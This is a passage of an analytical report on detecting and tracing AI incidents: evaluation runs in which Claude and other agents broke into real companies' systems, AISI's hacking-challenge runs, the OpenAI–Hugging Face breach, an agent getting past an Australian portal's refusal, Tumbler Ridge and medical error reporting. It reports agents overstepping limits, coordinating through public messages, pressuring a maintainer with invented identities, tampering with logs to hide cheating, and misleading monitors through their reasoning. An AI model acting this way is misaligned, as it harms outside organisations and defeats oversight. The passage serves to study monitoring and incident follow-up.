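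The incidents in the study were mostly outages, delays and failed deployments at one company, before AI agents were in wide use, so the percentages may not carry over to safety near-misses. The 38.3% that the monitors missed is also a share of only the incidents that somebody found, so it leaves out any that neither a monitor nor a person noticed. If there were many of those, the share of all incidents that the monitors caught was well below the study's 61.7%.

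A developer can close a gap quickly once a person reports it. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling firms had gained access to models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and the company contained it within 90 minutes of finding out, according to The Next Web. But people can only report what they notice, and at least two of the companies that Claude models broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

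### Anthropic's first search

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, Anthropic started reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. It stopped all such evaluations that day, had identified three incidents by the next day, and published them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet.

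All three incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one installation gave the model a way into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

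The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months, which Rep. Casar's office complained about in a letter to the company. Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation and came across runs that its search had left out. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept the run going. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also got into an outside organisation's machine, believing the machine was part of the exercise.

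A search can leave out the relevant transcript, or include it without identifying the event. Anthropic describes the first kind of failure. It wanted to disclose quickly and used an AI agent for the search, which missed that set of transcripts. A much simpler monitor might have caught the run in January by counting attempts to quit the same task. There were eight, which is a good sign that something is wrong with the test.

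### When the model's own account misleads

The transcripts of these runs include the models' reasoning, the text a model writes for itself between actions. Anthropic relied heavily on this reasoning in July. In it, the models had kept describing the real internet as a simulation, so the company judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends.

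In September Anthropic revised that explanation, attributing the behaviour to two faults in the models as well as to the faulty set-up. It calls one "biased reasoning", which means reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

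The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers took the results the model had received during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of it. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model then said more often that the systems might be real, but acted in much the same way. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

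Replays also made the one reassuring event less reassuring. In July Anthropic had noted that its most recent model stopped by itself when it realised its target was real. When researchers re-ran the model from the point where it had backed off, it backed off again only about 5% or 6% of the time. This figure is rough because the replays used simulated responses. But if it is anywhere near right, the incident ended mostly by luck, and nobody could have known that from the transcript, which records only one of the ways the run could have gone.

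### Monitors tested on known cases

Anthropic also checked whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One, called "auto mode", checks each action in its coding product before allowing it. Another, the offline monitor, uses a model to read transcripts after the event, then applies a second filter.

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
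|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed the incident |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Research model | 7% | Would have flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The offline monitor would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor relied on that description and treated the actions as permitted. When researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

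Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and following up a flag from either version, would have caught all three incidents, but it would also double the cost and add false alarms. Only hiding the reasoning is the more obvious fix, but it would probably have missed the research model's incident, where the monitor flagged only the reasoning. Anthropic says it is making the offline monitor harder to mislead and has added another classifier aimed at incidents like these.

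A more sensitive monitor might not have been more useful. The filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would have flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts, including many before the model reached the internet. But the filters react to hacking itself, and Anthropic had asked the models to hack something. The company leaves the filters off in these tests because they would flag so much. A reviewer needs to know whether the machine under attack belongs to a stranger, and the transcript may not show that. Anthropic reports that its new real-time monitors catch the behaviour reliably, but it built them after the incidents, so one would expect that result.

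### The wider search and what it proves

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. The search included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training runs, and logs of agents started by other agents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. A Claude model then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

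Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence of how well the search finds incidents that nobody knew of. Suppose the search has the same chance *p* of catching each incident, independently of the others. Its chance of catching all four is then *p*⁴, which is 66% for a search that catches 90% of incidents, 24% for one that catches 70%, and about 6% for one that catches half. The usual statistical convention is to rule out values of *p* that would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. Solving *p*⁴ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.47, so finding four out of four is compatible with a search that misses more than half of all incidents. If the records held two more incidents, a search that weak would miss both about 28% of the time.

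Even this assumes that the four incidents were a fair test, and they were not. Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. All four came from exercises that one firm had built, and each run contained between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so it left far more traces than an event that consists of one submitted form. Both searches also relied on AI models to recognise incidents, so an incident that one search overlooked may have been hard for the other to spot for the same reason.

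The phrase "similar or worse severity" also leaves out most near-misses. Claude sent the Philadelphia tip in July, but Anthropic found it only after publishing the results of the wider search. The search either did not include that run, missed the tip, or counted it as too minor to list. Any of these would be understandable in a search for break-ins, but it means the count of four can't be used to measure how often Claude does things to strangers without permission.

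Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would not help much, because the events are so rare. If staff read 3,000 and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, which would mean hundreds of thousands of missed events among the more than 470 million unflagged transcripts. Planting test incidents would be more informative. A search that found all 59 of 59 planted incidents would probably be catching at least 95% of similar ones. But staff can only plant the kinds of incident they have thought of, so the test would not show how well the search finds other kinds. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have been expecting a homicide tip, for example.

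### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that July. The institute had set seven models a hacking challenge over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* gives this total, so readers can calculate how often the event happened when it could have. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

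The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. A monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have raised the alarm sooner, but AISI had none. If the traffic had been less conspicuous, the behaviour might have gone on for longer.

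But once AISI knew, it could examine every run with automated scans and expert readers, because there were only 122. This makes its count of ten much more useful than Anthropic's four. AISI can calculate a rate, 8.2% of runs, and compare it with the rate after it changes the test or the models. It can also compare models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of its 43 (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one out of its 35 (about 3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs between them. From the count of 19 actions alone, nobody could have told whether Mythos 5 behaved worse or AISI had simply tested it more.

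However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the actions came mainly from one agent's sustained line of activity. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had, and the rate could be quite different if AISI repeated the test.

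The 8.2% figure should not be applied to products on sale, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* also warns. To see the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and models seem more inclined to break rules when a task looks impossible. Each of these conditions probably pushed the rate up.

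Anthropic's figures show how much the conditions matter. Its first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, about 0.004%. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, even though both figures include Mythos 5. AISI counted attempts as well as break-ins, used one difficult challenge and gave every run internet access, while Anthropic's total mixes many different tests and comes from a search known to be incomplete. A rate for a released product would have to come from customers' ordinary use of it, with its filters on, and in those runs the developer usually can't see what happened to the output.

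## Following up when a customer or user has the output

How much a developer can learn about ordinary use depends on how the customer accessed the model. Suppose a nurse asks for a child's dose and gets ten times the right amount. To reconstruct what happened, someone needs her prompt, the model's output, her decision and the outcome for the child. Different organisations hold this information, and laws or contracts often stop them from combining it.

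### Five routes from a model to a patient

| Route | Who holds the prompt and output | Who knows the decision | Who knows the outcome | Main obstacle to joining them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chat product | Developer | Nurse | Hospital | Medical privacy law; the hospital may not know she asked a chatbot |
| Product built by a deployer | Deployer, and often the developer for a limited time | Nurse, sometimes the deployer | Hospital | Contract limits on sharing and reading the data |
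| Resale through a cloud company | Customer, sometimes the cloud company | Nurse | Hospital | Cloud terms that often keep the developer out |
| Contract under which the developer keeps no data | Customer, if it saves them | Nurse | Hospital | The developer has deleted its half |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the model | Nurse | Hospital | The developer has no connection to the running copy |

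A developer can see the most when the output came from its own chat product. If the nurse asked on her phone, the developer has the whole conversation, and if she comes back an hour later to complain about the dose, it learns part of the outcome without having to ask. But HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, generally bars a hospital from sending a patient's chart to an outside company like this without the patient's permission. An exception lets hospitals report safety problems with a product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to its maker, but a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't regulated by the FDA.

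When a software firm builds the nurse's tool on another company's model, the firm gets the complaints. The model's developer may keep copies of the prompts for a few weeks to look for abuse, but the contract limits what else it can do with them. A careful firm also removes names before passing a prompt on. This protects the child's privacy, but the developer then can't tell whether two questions an hour apart were about the same patient.

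When a cloud company resells a developer's model, it runs the model on its own machines, and customers take complaints to its support desk. The developer may hear that a customer had trouble with a dose without ever seeing the customer's exchange with the model.

Customers with the most sensitive work often ask for contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their exchanges. The developer therefore knows least about some of the uses where an error would matter most. It also can't search old exchanges, the way Anthropic did when it found that its bioweapon filters had been off.

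When a model's weights are downloadable, the developer can't count the runs, so it can't calculate an error rate from the errors it hears about. It also can't withdraw a faulty version from computers that already have it.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident can be scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and firms that build on a model, and conclude that several of these organizations have to monitor for incidents. They also warn that logging what users type creates privacy risks, which count against keeping everything in case someone needs it later.

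### What follows a refusal or a ban

When a model refuses a dangerous request or a developer closes an account, the log records that a barrier worked, but usually nobody knows what the person does next. They may give up, rephrase the request, open another account, try a rival's chatbot or download a model without filters. Many of the people a model refuses were never going to hurt anybody. A refusal is a near-miss only if the request could have led to harm, and the log seldom shows whether it could have.

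Developers can easily count rephrased requests within a conversation. It is harder for them to connect new accounts to old ones, and they can't see when someone moves to another provider. After a ban, the developer's reviewers also can't read what the person asks next. That doesn't justify leaving a dangerous user online, but the best time to decide whether anyone else needs to know is when the developer bans the user, because it may not get another chance.

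OpenAI is about to produce many more of these events. On 30 October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that it might pause accounts after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. It also plans to tell parents when it pauses a teenager's account for this reason. Unlike OpenAI, parents can see what happens next, so OpenAI could learn some outcomes by asking them to reply to these alerts. That would work only if the alerts arrived, and Common Sense Media, a non-profit, found in October that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

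### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged extensive activity by a user describing scenarios involving gun violence (Mother Jones, 2026). About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold for a referral, and OpenAI banned the account without telling the police.

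That threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning from what they could see at the time. The decision is defensible if the threshold is read literally, since few people would call an attack eight months away imminent. But the rule itself is weak, because it asked reviewers to judge timing from chats in which a user may never mention a date.

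The ban did not end her use of ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public. Mother Jones has since published conversations she had with the chatbot. In one, ChatGPT advised her on avoiding its safeguards, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026). Others, from the months before the attack, concerned an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. Any conversations after the June ban must have come from an account that OpenAI had not connected to her.

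OpenAI learned from the news how its near-miss had ended. It then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and later gave them the attacker's second account. Such follow-up works only when a crime gets enough coverage for the company to learn the attacker's name. If she had injured one person and a local paper had left out her name, the June record would probably still show the account as dealt with.

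Others also had information about the shooter. Castanet reported that police had visited her family's home several times over mental health concerns. She had built a simulation of a shopping-mall massacre on the gaming platform Roblox and had apparently posted on a website devoted to gore. YouTube and Roblox removed accounts linked to her after the attack, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). A referral in June 2025 might therefore have reached officers who already knew the address. It might have persuaded them to search for weapons, or led to another visit that changed nothing.

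### How the referral rules changed

According to O'Leary's letter, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will refer the case, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. The company also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes chief executive Sam Altman's April apology for not alerting the police.

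The wording of the threshold has changed little. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still uses the phrase "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but the amount a user must say before reviewers can conclude that the risk exists has changed.

According to the letter, OpenAI began working on the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which was before the shooting. If it had rechecked its closed cases against the new criteria then, the June account might have come up again. The decisive changes may have come only after the attack, since O'Leary doesn't date each one. Even so, a developer that loosens its criteria should recheck the cases it closed under the old ones. It already has the list, and some of those people may still be planning something.

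After the attack, everybody knew the outcome, but the province could not get the chats. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner had also asked for records of the shooter's interactions with the chatbot, opened an investigation in June when OpenAI did not comply, and issued an order in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province is also suing OpenAI in California and wants the case to stay there, partly because the chat logs and the company's internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

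CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the chat logs in the lawsuits to be made public with narrow redactions. OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts companies from disclosing users' electronic communications, but the judge found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The ruling casts doubt on companies' treatment of user privacy as a firm legal barrier to sharing records, though it concerns sealing documents in one set of lawsuits and doesn't settle the question for every developer.

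### Reporting the wrong people

OpenAI said in February that police arriving unannounced can be distressing and that over-enforcement raises privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The numbers support this argument against reporting far more users, though it can sound self-serving after the eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge.

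Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A review process that catches 90 of the 100, and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the others, would send the police the names of 90 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people. The innocent people would include novelists, worried parents and people with intrusive thoughts. Some people would stop talking to the chatbot about violence, including a few it might have dissuaded.

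OpenAI is also under pressure over privacy. While Canadian ministers were pressing it to tell the police more, four Canadian privacy regulators found that it had violated federal and provincial privacy laws, as BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reports.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figures for arrests or charges, for earlier quarters, or for the users or conversations the referrals came from. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the referrals involved people plotting violence and how many involved novelists.

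Two referrals whose outcomes are partly known show how much the missing information could matter. In Florida, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff. Officers found that he had been harassing the woman by phone and online, and arrested him. In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report. The police had evidence from the woman, so the referral looks well founded, even though nobody can prove that he would have attacked her.

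In the other, less clear case, Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before a conditional release in August, and his lawyer denies his guilt. The referral may have saved a child if the accusation is right, but it is itself a harm event if the accusation is wrong.

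In both cases, the investigators reportedly received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those messages alone are poor evidence of intent, because the replies could show that the user was answering a chatbot's suggestions for a story, or that the chatbot had encouraged him. Investigators would also need the replies to determine whether the model had behaved dangerously.

Two hundred referrals a quarter is about three per working day, few enough for OpenAI to follow up on all of them. Three months after a referral, it could ask the agency whether officers found the person, whether they found weapons or a victim, and whether they closed the case as unfounded. Some agencies would refuse to answer. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing such figures.

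Following up on referrals would still leave out the larger group of people whom OpenAI bans but does not refer, which included the owner of the Tumbler Ridge account. The public knows about that account only because of what its owner later did. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts it banned that month, and OpenAI presumably doesn't know what became of most of their owners. The threshold was badly wrong if there were five such accounts, but if there were 5,000 and the other 4,999 people did nothing, it is much harder to say what the reviewers should have done.

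### Errors that reach patients

Health care ought to be the easiest place to find out what AI errors lead to, because the person with the output usually has no wish to hide the outcome and hospitals keep detailed records of what happens to their patients. In August 2026, ECRI, an American non-profit that works on patient safety, published a survey of 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure (ECRI, 2026). Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

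The 9% is about 11 of the 124 people who answered. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, and ECRI doesn't state how it chose them. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. But safety managers work away from the bedside and may never hear about an error that a nurse corrects right away. The answers are also beliefs that nobody checked against patients' records.

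The 9% is a share of respondents, not an error rate. A respondent whose hospital used an AI tool 100,000 times counts the same as one whose hospital used it twice, so the survey cannot show what share of wrong outputs go on to affect care. Dividing 9 by 31 gives 29%, but this is not that share either, because both figures count respondents rather than outputs.

The survey's most useful finding may be that 35% of respondents were unsure whether they had encountered an error, even though their job is to know about errors. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) offer an explanation in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They argue that the failures that matter most in ordinary work are plausible, so users overlook them and come to treat them as normal. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new data, but the survey result is consistent with their argument.

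They also describe how a weakly supported output can stop looking uncertain when somebody turns it into a polished document. This is a particular problem with ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Ambient scribes were the AI tools that ECRI's respondents encountered most often (37%). If a scribe leaves out an allergy and the doctor signs the note, the error becomes part of the chart. Anyone who later checks the scribe's draft against the chart will find that the two agree.

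### Device reports with the cause missing

In the United States, AI products that count as medical devices fall under a reporting system that long predates current models. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, so the system covers some near-misses as well as harm. These reports start from something that went wrong with a device or a patient, and they often lack the information needed to trace the problem to the AI.

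Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices with AI components. They judged that 108 of the events (25%) were potentially related to the AI, and that another 148 reports (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. The share of events potentially related to the AI could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%. An infusion pump with an AI component can also fail because of a cracked tube, and if the report contains only "device did not perform as expected", a reader can't tell which was at fault.

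*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's reports on AI devices it authorised from 2010 to 2023. It concluded that the existing system is inadequate for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. The FDA designed the system for hardware that breaks. An AI tool may work exactly as built and still do badly on patients unlike those in its training data, but nobody files a malfunction report because nothing seems to have malfunctioned.

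Most general-purpose chatbots and many AI scribes fall outside device regulation, so their makers send no such reports. ECRI notes that health care has no central system for tracking how often AI tools give wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

### Ways to recover the outcome

A developer can start by contractually requiring deployers to pass on complaints and known harm within a set time, and to make their own customers do the same. A hospital's report need not contain any patient data. Developers' systems commonly attach an identifier to each response, so the hospital's software could store that identifier beside the nurse's decision and later send it back with a short code meaning "wrong, caught before use". The developer would then look up the exchange. This would work well for ordinary deployers but badly under a no-data contract, because the developer would have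 deleted the exchange and the customer would have to keep it instead.

Deployers have reasons to resist such a clause, since they would be collecting evidence against themselves and a small firm may lack the staff to follow up with its customers. A developer that insists on the clause may lose business to one that doesn't. The clause would be easier to obtain if every large developer, or a regulator, asked for it.

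The decision is often the hardest part to recover, because nobody writes it down. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people using AI for high-stakes work record a justification for what they decide, in their own words. If the nurse had to note why she gave a dose, a reviewer could later tell whether she had followed the chatbot, checked a reference book or ignored both. But nurses are busy, and if the note were compulsory for every question, they would soon start writing "as per protocol". It would make more sense to require it only for a few dangerous drugs.

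Calling people back is more reliable than a form. ECRI investigates the reports it receives and follows up with the person who sent each one, so it can ask what happened to the patient. A call can settle an ambiguous report in five minutes, although for some errors the caller has to wait weeks for an outcome to ask about. The method takes staff time and reaches only people who reported something, so it would miss the 35% who were unsure whether they had seen an error.

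A developer or hospital can learn about unreported events by choosing a random sample of outputs and following each case as far as it can. A hospital might take 300 AI answers about doses from the past month, have a pharmacist check them, and trace every wrong one through the patient's chart. Because the sample is random, the result isn't skewed towards dramatic errors or conscientious reporters. The main drawbacks are that the work needs skilled staff and intrudes on people's privacy. The sample may also miss rare harms, and cases that investigators fail to trace can distort the estimate.

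Sampling is harder for refusals and bans, because people who meant harm are unlikely to answer a survey about it. An independent body with legal authority could match a sample of banned accounts to court records and return only totals, so OpenAI would learn how many of those people later committed violence but not which ones. This would still involve checking the names of many innocent people against criminal records, and some countries would not allow it.

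Government requests for user data already give developers one kind of signal about outcomes. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gives governments user data only under valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026. Such a request often means that something has happened, or that someone fears it will. OpenAI could find some of the cases its monitors missed by checking whether they had ever flagged the accounts concerned.

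Linked health records offer the widest view. The FDA built its Sentinel system to watch for side effects of drugs already on the market, using insurance claims and medical records that cover many millions of people. The insurers and health systems keep the data on their own computers in a common format. The FDA sends each of them the same query, and they run it and generally return summary counts rather than individual patients' records.

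Sentinel can connect a drug to a later stroke because insurance claims show that a pharmacy dispensed the drug, but they don't show whether a chatbot suggested the dose. To use the same method for AI, hospitals would have to record which tool and version they used for which patient, and when. Investigators could then compare overdoses among similar patients treated with and without the tool. They would have to account for differences between hospitals, since those that buy AI early may be richer and better staffed. They would also have to account for developers replacing models every few months, which may leave too few patients on any one version.

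Such a comparison would also miss the wrong dose that the nurse caught, because insurance claims don't record injuries that never happened. It could show that patients suffered more harm after a hospital adopted a tool, but someone would still have to examine the prompts and outputs to find out why.

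## Tracing what an AI agent did on other organisations' systems

A hospital can at least look up the patient to find out what a wrong dose led to. When an AI agent acts on another organisation's website, the record is split between the developer and that organisation, as it was in Philadelphia. The developer has the transcript, but it seldom shows what the action led to there.

The recipient's web server typically logs the time of each request, the page requested, the network address it came from and a label for the visitor's browser. The visitor's software supplies that label, so an agent using an ordinary browser sends the same one as a person would. The address often belongs to a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of customers. Neither the label nor the address identifies the model, the run or the company that started the run.

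To join the developer's record of an event with the recipient organisation's, someone has to recognise the traffic as an agent's, attribute it to a developer, notify the other side, compare the two records and agree on what happened. A developer that finds the event first already knows whose agent it was, but a recipient has to start from the first step. The breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence of how far a capable recipient can get.

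### Hugging Face: the victim disclosed first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that the company had caught earlier that week. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to pick out real threats from routine alerts, had flagged the compromise by correlating security signals. The company concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, taking many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived machines. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then reconstructed the timeline in hours by running an openly available model on its own computers, which few victims could do.

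Even so, the company could not attribute the attack. It said it did not know which model had powered the agents, and it reported the intrusion to the police as it would any other.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it did so as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached its data. For three days, the two companies held both halves of the record between them and had been in contact, but neither knew they were looking at the same event.

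On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its research network. Staff traced it to a test of hacking skills but saw no link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had left in an account on an outside storage service. They called Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two because its own investigators had found that the attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's evidence also included the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI machine.

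Both companies had independently found the same credentials, storage account and machine name, so a coincidence was unlikely. Any one of these matches alone would only have suggested a link, because strangers can pick up a leaked credential and several people can misuse the same storage account.

OpenAI (2026) went public on 21 July and said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI detected the activity on its own network without outside help, but did so three days after Hugging Face had published and needed Hugging Face's evidence to learn what it had led to.

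Network addresses alone would have been a poor guide to who was responsible, because the agents had routed some of their traffic through other people's systems. An investigator who traced that traffic back one step would have found another victim. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI said agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two.

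Blame fell on the wrong people for a while. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face revised its account after publishing a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. Hugging Face changed the stated duration of the attack and its description of the datasets. On 30 July it also corrected what it had written about third parties, to say that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI was running, had taken no part in OpenAI's use of it. Hugging Face made these corrections after both companies had identified the culprit and were cooperating.

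The developer's half of the record may also be less reliable than it looks. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the evaluator. When an agent may have tampered with a transcript, the recipient's log matters more, because it may be the only copy the agent could not edit.

By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Earlier, in May, agents in unrelated training runs had created a repository on the site using access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally left public. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. To Hugging Face, a repository created with a user's own token would look like that user's work, so the company would have had little reason to investigate.

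### The Australian portal: the developer knew first

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up what the Australian government spends on medicine. A Medicare statistics portal refused its request for information, and the agent found a way round the refusal. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) attributes the date to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese.

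OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing what its models had done. It told Services Australia, the agency that administers the portal, on 10 September, three months after the break-in. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the notice went to a general inbox and that the agency later passed it to the cybersecurity centre of the Australian Signals Directorate. The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, said that staff check that inbox once a day and that many of its messages are hoaxes, according to Axadle's *Australia condemns ‘unacceptable’ rogue hacking attack targeting OpenAI*. OpenAI's notice probably looked like another hoax.

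Once the agency had the notice, it could establish what the agent had reached. The files were not public, but officials said the files held aggregated statistics and that investigators had found no evidence of access to personal information. The agent had also visited three other government sites, which officials classed as authorised access to public material. A forensic investigation was still under way when officials gave these answers, so the finding about personal information was provisional.

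*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI apologised on 29 September and acknowledged that it should have done more to notify the government promptly and work with it. The delay is harder to excuse because OpenAI had acted quickly in July. When its staff realised on 5 July that agents had compromised software made by JFrog, the company told JFrog about the flaw the next day. Software companies have decades of practice at reporting flaws to one another, but OpenAI seems to have had no comparable routine for telling the owner of a website that one of its agents had accessed it without authorisation.

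### The visa applications and Anthropic's October report

Anthropic found most of its October cases by widening the transcript review it had begun in July. According to the company, as quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), reviewers first looked for incidents as severe as the summer's break-ins, then for milder ones in which a model had used real websites in ways nobody intended. They found the 20 visa applications in this wider search.

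Anthropic told the State Department on Thursday 8 October 2026 about the 20 visa applications its AI agent had submitted. A department official said that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had compromised its systems, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The official said the agent submitted 19 of the applications in August and the other in May, but press accounts disagree about the year. PJ Media dates the August applications to 2025, while HuffPost's Greek edition, in *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, dates them to 2026. The department therefore learned of those 19 either more than thirteen months or one to two months after the agent submitted them.

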